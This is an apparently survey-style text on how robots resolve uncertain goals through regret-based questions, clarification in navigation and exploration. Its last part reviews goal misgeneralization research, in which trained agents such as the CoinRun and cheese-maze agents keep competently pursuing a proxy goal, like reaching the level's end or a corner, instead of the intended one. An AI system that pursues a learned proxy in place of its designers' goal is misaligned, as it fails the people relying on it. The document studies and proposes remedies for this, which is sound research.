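A decision region treats every decision as a success or a failure. Regret also measures how bad a wrong choice would be, and Regan and Boutilier use it to choose questions. Their planner computes the minimax-regret policy and the adversary's rival policy. It then multiplies the width of each reward's possible range by the number of times either policy is expected to collect that reward. The planner asks whether the reward with the highest product is at least the midpoint of its range. Each answer halves that range, and the planner recomputes the policy and repeats the process until the largest possible regret is acceptable.

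Suppose g is between 0 and 4 on the two-route map, and a swamp far from both routes costs between 0 and 100 per cell. The swamp has the wider range, but neither route crosses it, so its product is zero. The robot therefore asks whether g is at least 2. If g is less than 2, the short route is best. Otherwise, choosing each route half the time reduces the largest average regret from 1.5 to 1. The user may accept that. If not, asking whether g is at least 3 determines which route is best.

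Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 small random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. Regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. At the end, the ranges of possible reward values still added up to 67.8% of their original total. The system asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few. Always asking about the widest range left only 15.6% of the original uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly.

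The planner usually had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, and needed the rest to prove that the policy was good. A larger problem, about dividing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the combinations.

The simulated users in these tests always answered correctly. Real people find it hard to put a number on a reward, although Regan and Boutilier point out that the system can rephrase each question as a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. People may also confuse the reward for a step with the value of what it leads to.

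### Questions about whole paths

Comparing two routes on a screen is usually easier than judging a single reward. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, designed a system for factories that uses such comparisons. A manager draws areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits on a map. The robot then shows the manager pairs of paths to learn how much extra time it should take to obey each rule. It can drive the best path found so far while it waits for answers, so the manager can respond whenever convenient.

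The system divides the possible weights into equivalence regions, each containing all the weights for which the same path is best. It chooses questions that rule out as many regions as possible, weighting each region by its probability. An older method chooses questions that remove the largest volume of weights, which can be misleading because regions differ greatly in size. If g could be anything up to 1,000, values above 3 would make up 99.7% of the range, but they all lead to the long route. Asking whether g is above 500 would remove half the range and probably leave the robot no closer to a decision.

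In simulations based on a real factory, with 26 to 52 rules and answers that were right about 90% of the time, the newer method identified the best path within 30 questions in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for the older method. In a test where 20% of the answers were wrong, the figures were 42% and 20%.

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) also consider how much a mistake would increase the cost. The robot picks two paths, each best for some plausible weights, and shows the user the pair for which choosing the wrong path would increase the cost by the largest factor. For example, when g is 0, the cost of the long route is 2.5 times that of the short one. The robot multiplies these factors by the probabilities of the weights, so that a large but unlikely increase doesn't determine every question.

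One test was a navigation task with 18 areas that a user liked or disliked the robot crossing. With maximum-regret questions, nearly all trials found the best path after five questions. With a method that maximized information about the weights, the average path cost was still about 15% above the best after eight questions, even though the two methods learned the weights equally badly. In a separate driving simulation, maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer, because large differences in cost are easier to recognize. The simulated user chose the truly better option 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the other method.

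But what the robot learned for one trip didn't reliably help with another. Wilde and colleagues found no correlation between how well a set of weights did on one navigation task and how well it did with a different start and goal. Each weight applied to a single area, so the robot learned little about other areas from the answers about one trip. The same problem arises on the two-route map. Knowing that g is below 3 is enough to choose the route until the new gate opens, after which the robot has to know whether g is below 1.

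Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide what the robot should learn, including how to behave in places it will work later. Their method chooses the question after which two reward functions, drawn at random from those still plausible, are expected to agree the most. If g is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and agreement means having the same best route, two random values agree 58% of the time. Asking about 5 raises this to 76% on average, and asking about 3 raises it to 100%. The designer could instead define agreement as ranking a set of routes the same way, and include routes from other maps. In their experiments, this approach was up to 85% better than maximizing information at learning rewards that carried over to new settings. It also avoids computing the best path for every plausible reward function, which maximum-regret questions require.

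### Subgoals that nobody mentioned

People sometimes leave out a requirement because they think the robot can't avoid meeting it. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre. A metro route would reach the museum but might skip something the tourist wanted to see.

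The method looks for bottleneck states, which every successful route must pass through. The robot starts with a set of maps the user might have in mind and finds the bottlenecks on each one. To test a state, the planner gives it a large penalty and gives the goal a small reward. If the best plan still has a positive value, some route avoids the state, so it isn't a bottleneck. The user's unstated subgoals could be any subset of the bottlenecks.

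The robot asks no questions if it can visit all the candidates on the way to the goal. Suppose the candidates are the riverside, the city centre and a footbridge that has closed. The robot has to ask about the footbridge, because no plan will work if the tourist insists on it. If the tourist doesn't need it, the robot can visit the other two without asking about either. When the robot can reach some candidates separately but not together, it plans its questions to minimize their expected number.

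Tulli and colleagues tested this in four kinds of simulated grid. In three of them, at 8 by 8, the robot needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when it asked about every candidate. In the fourth, which was divided into four rooms and had fewer bottlenecks, it needed 3.2 with either approach. They ran only three trials per configuration, with no human participants. The method treats a question as worse than any detour, so the robot might go a long way out of its way to visit a place the user never cared about.

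### Using language to rule out features

A short instruction can make many questions unnecessary. If a person guides a robot arm close to themselves and far from a laptop, the reward might depend on either distance or both, but "Stay away from the laptop" shows which one matters. The system in *Masked IRL* combines demonstrations with such instructions. It represents the state of the arm and its surroundings as 19 numbers, and a large language model marks each as relevant or irrelevant to the instruction. During training, the system randomly changes the irrelevant numbers and penalizes the reward model if its output changes.

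This penalty is safer than deleting the numbers marked irrelevant, because the language model sometimes marks the wrong ones. With the penalty, the reward model can still use a wrongly marked number if the demonstrations provide enough evidence for it. In the tests, deleting the numbers worked well with perfect marks but poorly with the language model's marks.

The simulated users could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the case of ignoring all five. On average, the system needed 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a baseline that received the same instructions but did not mark the irrelevant numbers. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the system reduced regret by about 45% relative to the same baseline. Marking the irrelevant numbers perfectly would have reduced it by 59%.

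When an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the arm bends away from the table, the user probably meant the table. In tests with six simple preferences, the model's suggestions included the correct interpretation 76.4% of the time. The system doesn't ask the user to confirm its interpretation, although asking would be especially useful when none of the suggestions is correct.

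### Asking about a neglected feature

When a person teaches a robot to carry coffee, Merker and colleagues want the robot to find out whether the person didn't care how close the cup came to a laptop or just wasn't attending to it. Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup is always upright but passes the laptop at very different distances, the person was probably not controlling the distance. To judge how much variation is normal, the system simulates demonstrators who attend to each feature and others who ignore it. A language model can also remove features that are unlikely to matter for the task.

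The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns the reward, it relies mostly on the new demonstrations for that feature and mostly on the original ones for the other features.

A simulated robot on a 5-by-5 grid had to reach a goal while staying away from an obstacle. The first demonstrations neglected one of these two features. The method matched a version that was told in advance which feature was missing. Versions that queried features at random levelled off at a lower reward.

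A simulated arm also did better with this method than with random requests, whichever of its four features the first demonstrations neglected. But when that feature was the height of the cup above the table, the robot already earned a high reward before asking anything, so questions could improve little. The method selects features with weak evidence without checking whether they could change the plan, so the robot can ask questions that it would skip under a regret-based method.

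Twelve people took part in a study with a real robot arm. They knew all four objectives from the start, and each gave new demonstrations after three kinds of request. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature.

| Request | Average change in reward, as a share of the possible range | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Show me" with no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
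| The robot first shows what it would do | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| The robot names the feature it is unsure of | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The difference in reward was statistically significant, but the differences in workload and preference were not. Much of the improvement came from how the system weighted the demonstrations. Without this weighting, the demonstrations that followed a named feature changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. When the weighting was applied to all three kinds of demonstration, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature still helps, because it gives the robot a reason to assume that the person was attending to it.

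The robot's question was ambiguous. When it said it was unsure about the distance to the laptop, some people showed it how to keep a safe working distance, while others moved the arm as far away as possible. A robot could avoid this by showing two paths and asking which is better. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) develops this idea. Before each comparison, the robot assumes the person will attend to certain features, then chooses paths that differ in the features it has learned least about.

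### Features the robot doesn't have

The main objection to all these methods is that a robot can ask only about features it already represents. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying starts from a list of candidate features, and *Masked IRL* starts from a list of 19 numbers. The search for bottlenecks needs a set of states that the robot and the user share. If a delivery robot can't represent people on a bench, it can't ask whether to keep away from them. Its calculated regret may reach zero while it still drives past the bench, because the calculation covers only reward functions it can express.

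If the missing features are known to be worth at most e per step, they add at most 2e/(1 − γ) to the regret, by the same argument as for matching an expert's totals. But the robot can't find e by asking about the features it has.

A language model could suggest more features, though Merker and colleagues used theirs only to remove irrelevant ones. A longer list would also make their search harder, because the search covers every possible set of neglected features. There are 256 such sets with 8 features and about a million with 20.

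Users can sometimes fill the gap themselves. In the factory system designed by Wilde and colleagues, a manager could draw an area to avoid around the bench, and the robot could learn how important it is to avoid that area without any concept of people or benches. This works only if the manager thinks to mark the bench and the people stay near it.

A missing feature can also make a user's answers look inconsistent. Wilde and colleagues give the example of a warehouse operator whose preferences depend on the day of the week. The robot doesn't take the day into account, so the operator seems to make random mistakes. The system can tolerate this as long as the answers fit its model more often than not. A robot could treat persistent inconsistency as a sign that a feature is missing, but a careless user could produce the same pattern, and the robot couldn't tell from the answers alone that it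 should have asked about the day of the week.

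## Finding the right place from an ambiguous instruction

Someone in an office building hands a robot a parcel and says, "Take it to the table." The robot might not know where to go for any of three reasons:

- **Several tables fit.** The robot has seen the whole floor, and nothing in the instruction separates one table from the others.
- **The instruction leaves out a condition.** The parcel is heavy and needs a sturdy table, but the speaker didn't mention it.
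- **The robot hasn't seen the right table yet.** It is in the next room.

A robot can find an unseen table by looking further. Looking can also help when the instruction leaves out a condition, if the robot guesses what the condition is and can check it, for example by inspecting the table legs. But if four identical tables fit the instruction and the speaker has one in mind, the robot can't learn which one by looking. Looking can also reveal an ambiguity the robot didn't know about. A robot that has seen only one table doesn't know it has to choose until it sees a second.

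In *ProCompNav*, a robot searches a simulated building for an object such as a cabinet, normally collecting five candidates before asking yes/no questions to narrow them down. In the main test, it reached the right object in 23.7% of 831 runs. In 436 of the 634 failures, the right object was never among the candidates, so no question about them could have identified it. In another 134, the robot had found the right object but ruled it out during the questions. In the remaining 64, it chose the right object but didn't reach it.

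Success stayed at about 22% whether the instruction included one, two or three extra facts about the object, partly because a fact can be true of several candidates. Collecting six candidates instead of four before asking raised success from 19.4% to 25.5%, although the robot took less efficient routes.

### Looking and acting without asking

Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, present CLUE, a system that never asks the user anything. Given an order such as "locate the barrel with the hazardous content", it works as follows:

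1. A language model writes down the goal, the objects it has confirmed, the ones it suspects or has ruled out, and what is still uncertain.
2. It searches a map, which the robot builds from camera images as it moves, for places that match a concept such as "barrel". If a search for "red backpack" finds nothing, it can try "backpack" and then "bag".
3. The robot drives to a candidate, and a second model answers a specific question about the camera image, such as whether the barrel holds anything hazardous.
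4. If something blocks the view, the robot moves it. The language model then updates its notes and plans again, until it can answer the user or runs out of actions.

In the barrel task, one candidate turned out not to be a barrel and the other two were under tarps. The robot pulled off the tarps, read the signs underneath and found the dangerous chemicals.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CLUE on Spot, a four-legged robot, in two indoor areas of about 100 and 250 square metres and an outdoor area of about 1,000. The 15 tasks involved finding a specific object, finding something suitable for a purpose, or uncovering something hidden. They compared CLUE with a system that received step-by-step instructions and with NLMaps, which used the same map but always used the first search result and didn't change its plan.

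| System | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 14 of 15 | 175 s |
| CLUE | 13 of 15 | 223 s |
| NLMaps | 3 of 15 | 115 s |

The robot tried each task only once, so the difference between 13 and 14 means little, but the difference between 13 and 3 is large. NLMaps was fast partly because it stopped at the first wrong object.

A more detailed map did not remove the need to look again. On the nine tasks in the smallest area, the DAAAM system completed two and CLUE completed seven. DAAAM captioned everything on the map before receiving the task, so its captions often lacked the details that the task required. It also couldn't uncover hidden objects.

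The robot trials measured time and actions but not distance. In a separate test, CLUE's language model planned routes through random points on a grid. With six or more points, its routes were over 1.5 times as long as the shortest tour. CLUE therefore calculates a short tour and gives it to the language model as a suggestion.

One of CLUE's two failures came from a missing condition. When asked for "something to carry my robot outside", it suggested a packing box instead of a cart. A box does carry things, so inspecting it more closely might not have exposed the mistake, but asking whether the user wanted something with wheels probably would have.

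### Deciding when to interrupt someone

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, describe a search-and-rescue drone that can ask its operator questions. Suppose the order is "Pick up the medicine and deliver it to the injured person", and the drone has mapped the area but doesn't know where the medicine is. It decides what to do in five steps:

1. A language model drafts a plan and describes the target of each movement.
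2. For each target, the model gives every object on the map a probability of being the one the operator means. Objects at or above a fixed threshold become candidates.
3. If there are several candidates, the drone compares their sizes or distances, picks one at random, or asks the operator. It repeats this until one remains. (A random choice makes sense only if the operator would accept any of them.)
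4. A path planner finds routes to the target, including routes through things that may or may not be passable, such as smoke or a net.
5. The drone asks about these obstacles until the answers leave only one possible route.

In the last step, the drone plans its questions to minimize their expected penalty. Fang and colleagues set a penalty of 10 for each interruption and 1 for each object the operator has to check. Suppose the short route passes through smoke and a net, and a detour avoids both. The smoke has a 5% chance of being passable and the net a 50% chance. Asking about both at once incurs a penalty of 12. Asking about the smoke first incurs 11, and the drone needs to ask about the net only if the smoke is passable, so the expected penalty is 11 + 0.05 × 11 = 11.55. Starting with the net would give an expected penalty of 16.5. The drone therefore asks about the smoke first, and it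 never asks about a box that isn't on either route.

This calculation leaves out how much an answer would save. The drone interrupts the operator even if the detour is only a metre longer, whereas a method that asked questions to reduce regret could skip this one.

Fang and colleagues compared the system with a drone that never asked and one that asked about every uncertainty. They simulated 20 simple situations and 5 complex ones, running each five times. The real flights took place in an indoor area of 12 by 6 metres.

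| Measure | Never asks | Asks about everything | Asks when the plan depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simple simulations | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Success in complex simulations | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Success in real flights | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Questions per order in the real tests | 0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

In the simulations, the selective system needed 56.8% fewer questions than the one that asked about everything. The drone that never asked took longer routes even when it succeeded, because it avoided everything that might be an obstacle. In the real tests, two of the three orders didn't say which box held the medicine, and the drone that never asked flew to the nearest box, which was supposed to be an obstacle.

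The system also has a mode for working alongside a person without talking. The drone keeps a probability for each task the person might be heading for, and raises it when the person is close to the task or moving towards it. Each task's score is exp(−0.3 × distance + c), where c is 1 if the person is moving straight towards the task, 0 if at a right angle to it and −1 if directly away. If one task is 4 metres straight ahead and another is 2 metres to the side, their scores are 0.82 and 0.55, which makes the task ahead 60% likely. The drone blends this evidence with its earlier estimate and can act once a task is at least 50% likely. It joins the person if the task needs both of them and otherwise does a different task.

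The comparison drone always went to the nearest unfinished task. In the real trials, reading the person's movements cut the average time from 27.6 to 20.6 seconds and the total distance the person and drone travelled from 19.9 to 16.3 metres, without the drone asking any questions. In simulation, the total distance fell from 27.4 to 24.5 metres. The type of task determines which mode the system uses. Fang and colleagues leave for future work a drone that starts by watching and asks only when the person's movements are unclear.

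### Asking often enough to reach a chosen success rate

Fang and colleagues choose their probability threshold by hand, so an operator can't tell from it how often the right object will fall below it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets such a threshold from examples. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that applies this method to language-model planners. The language model gives each option a probability, and the robot keeps every option at or above the threshold. The robot acts if one option remains and asks for help if several do.

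Suppose the designers want the robot to succeed at least 90% of the time. They collect 99 example orders with known correct answers and record the probability that the language model gave to the correct option in each. They sort these probabilities and use the tenth lowest, say 0.25, as the threshold.

| Order | Kitchen table | Dining table | Desk | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take it to the table" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Asks: kitchen or dining table? |
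| "Take it to the table by the fridge" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Goes to the kitchen table |

If new orders come from the same kind of situation as the examples, the probability assigned to the correct option for a new order is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 numbers. It can fall below the threshold only if it is among the ten lowest, which happens at most 10% of the time, so the robot keeps the correct option at least 90% of the time. If the user answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action, it also succeeds at least 90% of the time.

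For a 95% success rate, the designers would use the fifth lowest number instead. If that number were 0.12, the dining table would stay on the list, so the robot would ask about the fridge order too.

The guarantee depends on deployment resembling the examples. If the designers collected them in homes with two or three tables, the 90% figure might not hold in a restaurant. That figure is also an average, so the robot could succeed 98% of the time in kitchens and much less often in offices. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks. If the language model always gave each of three options a probability of one third, the robot would ask every time.

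A table the robot hasn't seen is a further problem because the language model can't assign it a probability. KnowNo includes an option for "something not listed", which lets the robot stop and get help but gives it no information about where to look.

Later work tried to reduce unnecessary questions and to apply the same idea to exploration. *Introspective Planning* (2024), by Liang, Zhang and Fisac, gave the language model similar past cases, with explanations, before it evaluated the options. *Explore until Confident* (2024), by Ren, Clark and colleagues, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot had seen enough of a building to answer a question about it. While several answers remain possible, that robot keeps exploring instead of asking a person.

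### Whether more questions lead to more success

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, tested robots in simulated buildings with orders such as "Find a laptop", when there might be several laptops. A robot could ask about the object's appearance, its room, the route, or whether an object in view was the right one. It succeeded if it stopped within 1.5 metres of the right object. The researchers ran four existing systems twice, once letting them ask freely and once instructing them to consider the cost of each kind of question.

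| System | Questions when free to ask | Success | Questions with costs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 8.3 | 26.7% | 3.4 | 26.0% |
| COIN | 9.1 | 18.6% | 2.6 | 13.0% |
| MapGPT | 8.9 | 15.9% | 3.3 | 16.5% |
| NavGPT | 9.0 | 14.8% | 3.2 | 14.3% |

Three of the four did about as well with roughly three questions as with eight or nine. COIN did worse with fewer questions, possibly because it then asked none about the route, compared with an average of 3.6 per run when it was free to ask.

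Zhao and colleagues' own system, TANDEM, could ask up to ten questions. It succeeded in 35.3% of runs, asking 3.6 questions on average, compared with 20.0% when it couldn't ask but received a full description of the object at the start. Its average path was 38% longer when it could ask, because without answers it tended to stop searching too early.

Some of the 15-point improvement comes from help with the route rather than from resolving the ambiguity. TANDEM asked 1.3 questions per run about the route, and an answer such as "head past the dining area" helps even a robot that knows exactly which laptop to find. TANDEM asked more questions in hard runs than in easy ones (5.3 against 2.3) and succeeded less often in the hard runs (31% against 39%), so comparing runs by number of questions would make asking look harmful.

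Zhao and colleagues reduce the credit for a successful run each time the robot asks a question, to account for the user's effort. A successful run with one question about the room, one about the route and one to confirm the object gets about 0.60 instead of 1. TANDEM scored 21.4% with questions and 14.2% without. The second score is surprisingly low, since a robot that asks nothing should score its full success rate of 20.0%. The difference matches the penalty for one question about appearance and one about the room, so the researchers may have penalized the robot for the description it received at the start. Without that penalty, asking questions would improve the score by only 1.4 points.

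*ProCompNav* gives better evidence about which questions to ask because it compares three ways of choosing yes/no questions, each with a limit of four questions.

| Basis for choosing questions | Success | Average questions | Runs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's category only | 14.1% | 3.0 | 56% |
| A description of one candidate | 19.6% | 2.7 | 31% |
| A comparison of the candidates | 23.7% | 2.2 | 2% |

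The most successful robot asked the fewest questions. If one of two dressers has a television on top, asking about the television identifies the right dresser, while asking whether the dresser is wooden may not rule out either. An earlier method, which asked open-ended questions as soon as it found a possible match, averaged 1.2 questions per run and succeeded in 10.5% of runs. It often settled on the wrong object before it had seen the right one.

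The two sets of experiments show that a robot can ask many more questions without doing any better. Neither set changed only the number of questions allowed, so we can't tell from them how much a second or third question adds.

*Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's ability to ask questions separately from its navigation. The model sees pictures of several similar objects one at a time, with the right one last. For each picture, it can accept the object, reject it or ask about the target. The instruction ranges from a bare category, such as "bed", to a description with colour, surroundings and a distinctive feature. The researchers' small model, Light-CoNav, scored 68% with the fullest description but 6% with only the category. Every bed fits the word "bed", and the model tended to decide at once when it should have asked.

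Across all the descriptions, Light-CoNav scored 45% while asking 0.2 questions per picture. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model, scored 93% while asking about one. But the small model Light-CoNav was built from asked 2.7 questions per picture and scored only 8%. In full navigation runs, where the robot had to stop within 25 centimetres of the object, Light-CoNav succeeded 10% to 14% of the time with 1.3 to 1.7 questions.

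Questions also help less when the answers are unreliable. In *ProCompNav*, reversing 20% of the yes/no answers reduced success from 23.7% to 17.1%, because one wrong answer can permanently remove the right object from the list of candidates. Replacing 20% of the answers with "I don't know" reduced it only to 21.2%, since the robot could ask about something else.

People seem to prefer short questions. In an online study for *ProCompNav*, all 20 participants preferred yes/no questions to open-ended ones, and their median response time was 2.7 seconds for yes/no questions and 9.3 seconds for open-ended ones. In a second study, 14 of 20 participants preferred to wait while the robot explored and then answer its questions in one batch, even though this made the first wait longer.

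## Robots trained where two goals fit equally well

A robot that keeps a range for g or a list of possible tables can hedge between them or ask someone. A robot trained by trial and error usually has no such range or list. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network until its actions earn a high reward. If two goals call for the same actions throughout training, the reward doesn't favour either one. The network ends up with a single policy rather than a record of both goals, and its designers may not find out which goal the policy serves until the robot reaches a place where the two goals call for different actions.

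*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a simulated agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a partner visited them in the right order, so following the partner earned the same reward as finding the right order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and kept receiving penalties, although its inputs included the reward it had just received. An agent that gave some weight to both goals could have stopped following after the first few penalties.

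Goal misgeneralization means that an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. A robot that drives smoothly through an unfamiliar building to the wrong room fits this definition, but one that bumps into walls doesn't, because it has lost its skills. Shah and colleagues judge this by behaviour alone, so the term can apply even if nothing in the robot's network represents a goal.

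### Coins and cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported the first experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

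Even "go to the right end" was too simple a description, because the agents' two parts had learned different things. The critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come, had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. It gave its highest estimates near the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The actor, which chose the moves, had learned to move right. When the researchers made it possible to pass through the wall, the actor kept moving the character right in all 114 cases, even though the critic's estimate fell once the character was past the wall.

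In another experiment, the mouse was trained in the maze with the cheese in the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot within a square region in that corner, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16. Agents trained with wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that a mouse can head for the corner first and look for the cheese when it gets close, which takes few extra steps if the region is small.

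Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the network trained with the cheese in a region five squares wide. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the path forked, one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese also mattered, although only the walking distance determines how quickly the mouse can get there. The policy was roughly to head for the corner but turn off for cheese that looks close, which is neither of the two goals the researchers had in mind.

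Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels in the middle of the network that tracked where the cheese was. They could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer, in one of these channels. The network therefore had the information needed to find the cheese even in mazes where the mouse went to the corner. Networks trained with a region one or two squares wide never went after cheese outside the top-right area.

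### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggested that it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, using over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million test episodes. They simplified the game, partly because the original shrank its images so much that the line disappeared from the agent's view about half the time. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the mazes used in training, and tested each agent in 1,000 mazes.

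Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The likely explanation is that computers store images in red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and the green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and training doesn't favour one over the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that relied on the green channel went to the green line, and those that relied on the red channel went to the gem.

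To check this, they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, where a green line is invisible in the red channel. Given a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Agents' preference for green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. The channel therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

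Some agents behaved unlike any of the others. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing one trained robot may therefore not show how another would behave, even if both had the same training and performed equally well in it.

### How rare the revealing mazes can be

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who gave the mouse and cheese example, analyse how many such levels are needed in training.

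Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than some amount C short of the best possible result under the true goal. The definition requires only one such policy because the cheese may lie on one of several equally short paths to the corner, so a mouse can take an optimal path to the corner and still find the cheese.

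Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the goals so that the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1. Suppose training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. By the first theorem, if α is at most ε, training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level.

Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 2% of training mazes (α = 0.02), and a mouse passes training if its average shortfall is within 0.05 (ε = 0.05). A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the other 98% of mazes and at most 1 in each of the 2%, so its average shortfall is at most 0.02 and it passes. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of the mazes it meets after training, and it loses more than 0.8 in each of those, its average shortfall rises to more than 0.72.

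Such a policy can still pass when α is above ε. If following the proxy loses only 0.4 in each distinguishing level, the policy passes until α exceeds 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125. The theorem shows only that training could accept this policy. Whether training produces it depends on the network, the training algorithm and, as the colour experiments show, chance.

More precise training can help when α is above zero, because it makes ε smaller, but even perfect training may not be enough when α is zero. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that when two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, a training method that does not otherwise favor one capable agent over another may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in other situations. This resembles the reward ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe, where several reward functions fit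 the data even when the data is unlimited.

Short training runs can also make situations that distinguish the two goals rare. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields for protection, but earned no reward for them. Its training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around, so shields were nearly always useful. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost the same as one trained on runs of 200.

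### Training where the regret is highest

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the most regret. When a planner uses minimax regret to choose a route, an imaginary adversary picks the reward function, but in their training method the reward function is fixed and the adversary picks the levels. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary puts the cheese somewhere else.

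The second theorem states that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on every mix of the available levels. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy's regret on the levels it meets after training can't exceed its regret on the adversary's worst mix.
2. That worst-case regret is at most ε above the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve.
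3. The lowest achievable is zero, because the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can act optimally in all of them.

With ε at 0.05, a mouse that loses 0.8 in a single maze fails, because the adversary can present that maze every time. The share α no longer matters. If the adversary falls short of the worst mix by δ, the policy's loss is at most ε + δ. The third step can fail when the agent can't see the whole level. A mouse that can't tell where the cheese is will sometimes search in the wrong place, so the guarantee must allow for some unavoidable regret.

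Choosing the levels with the lowest reward would not work as well, because mazes with no route to the cheese could take up most of the training. Every policy does equally badly in these mazes, so they add nothing to a policy's regret, just as the heavy mud added nothing because it made every route worse.

The researchers tested both kinds of training in three simulated grid worlds. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and tested each trained agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Ordinary training sampled levels at random and needed the following shares of distinguishing levels to produce the intended behaviour:

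| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

The regret-based methods kept a collection of levels where the agent's estimated regret was high and trained on them repeatedly. One method, PLR, could only reuse levels it had already sampled, while another, ACCEL, also edited levels to make similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer.

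Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible result in each level. When ACCEL had the exact value, it worked in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. When there were no distinguishing levels, it worked only if its edits could create some.

In practice the best possible result is usually unknown, so the realistic version of these methods estimated it as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level. This estimate was so poor in Keys and Chests that ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that focused on collecting keys seldom opened many chests by luck. Suppose the best possible score in a level is 3 but the agent has never scored more than 1. When it scores 1 again, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0 although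 its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, so the adversary drops the level the agent most needs to train on.

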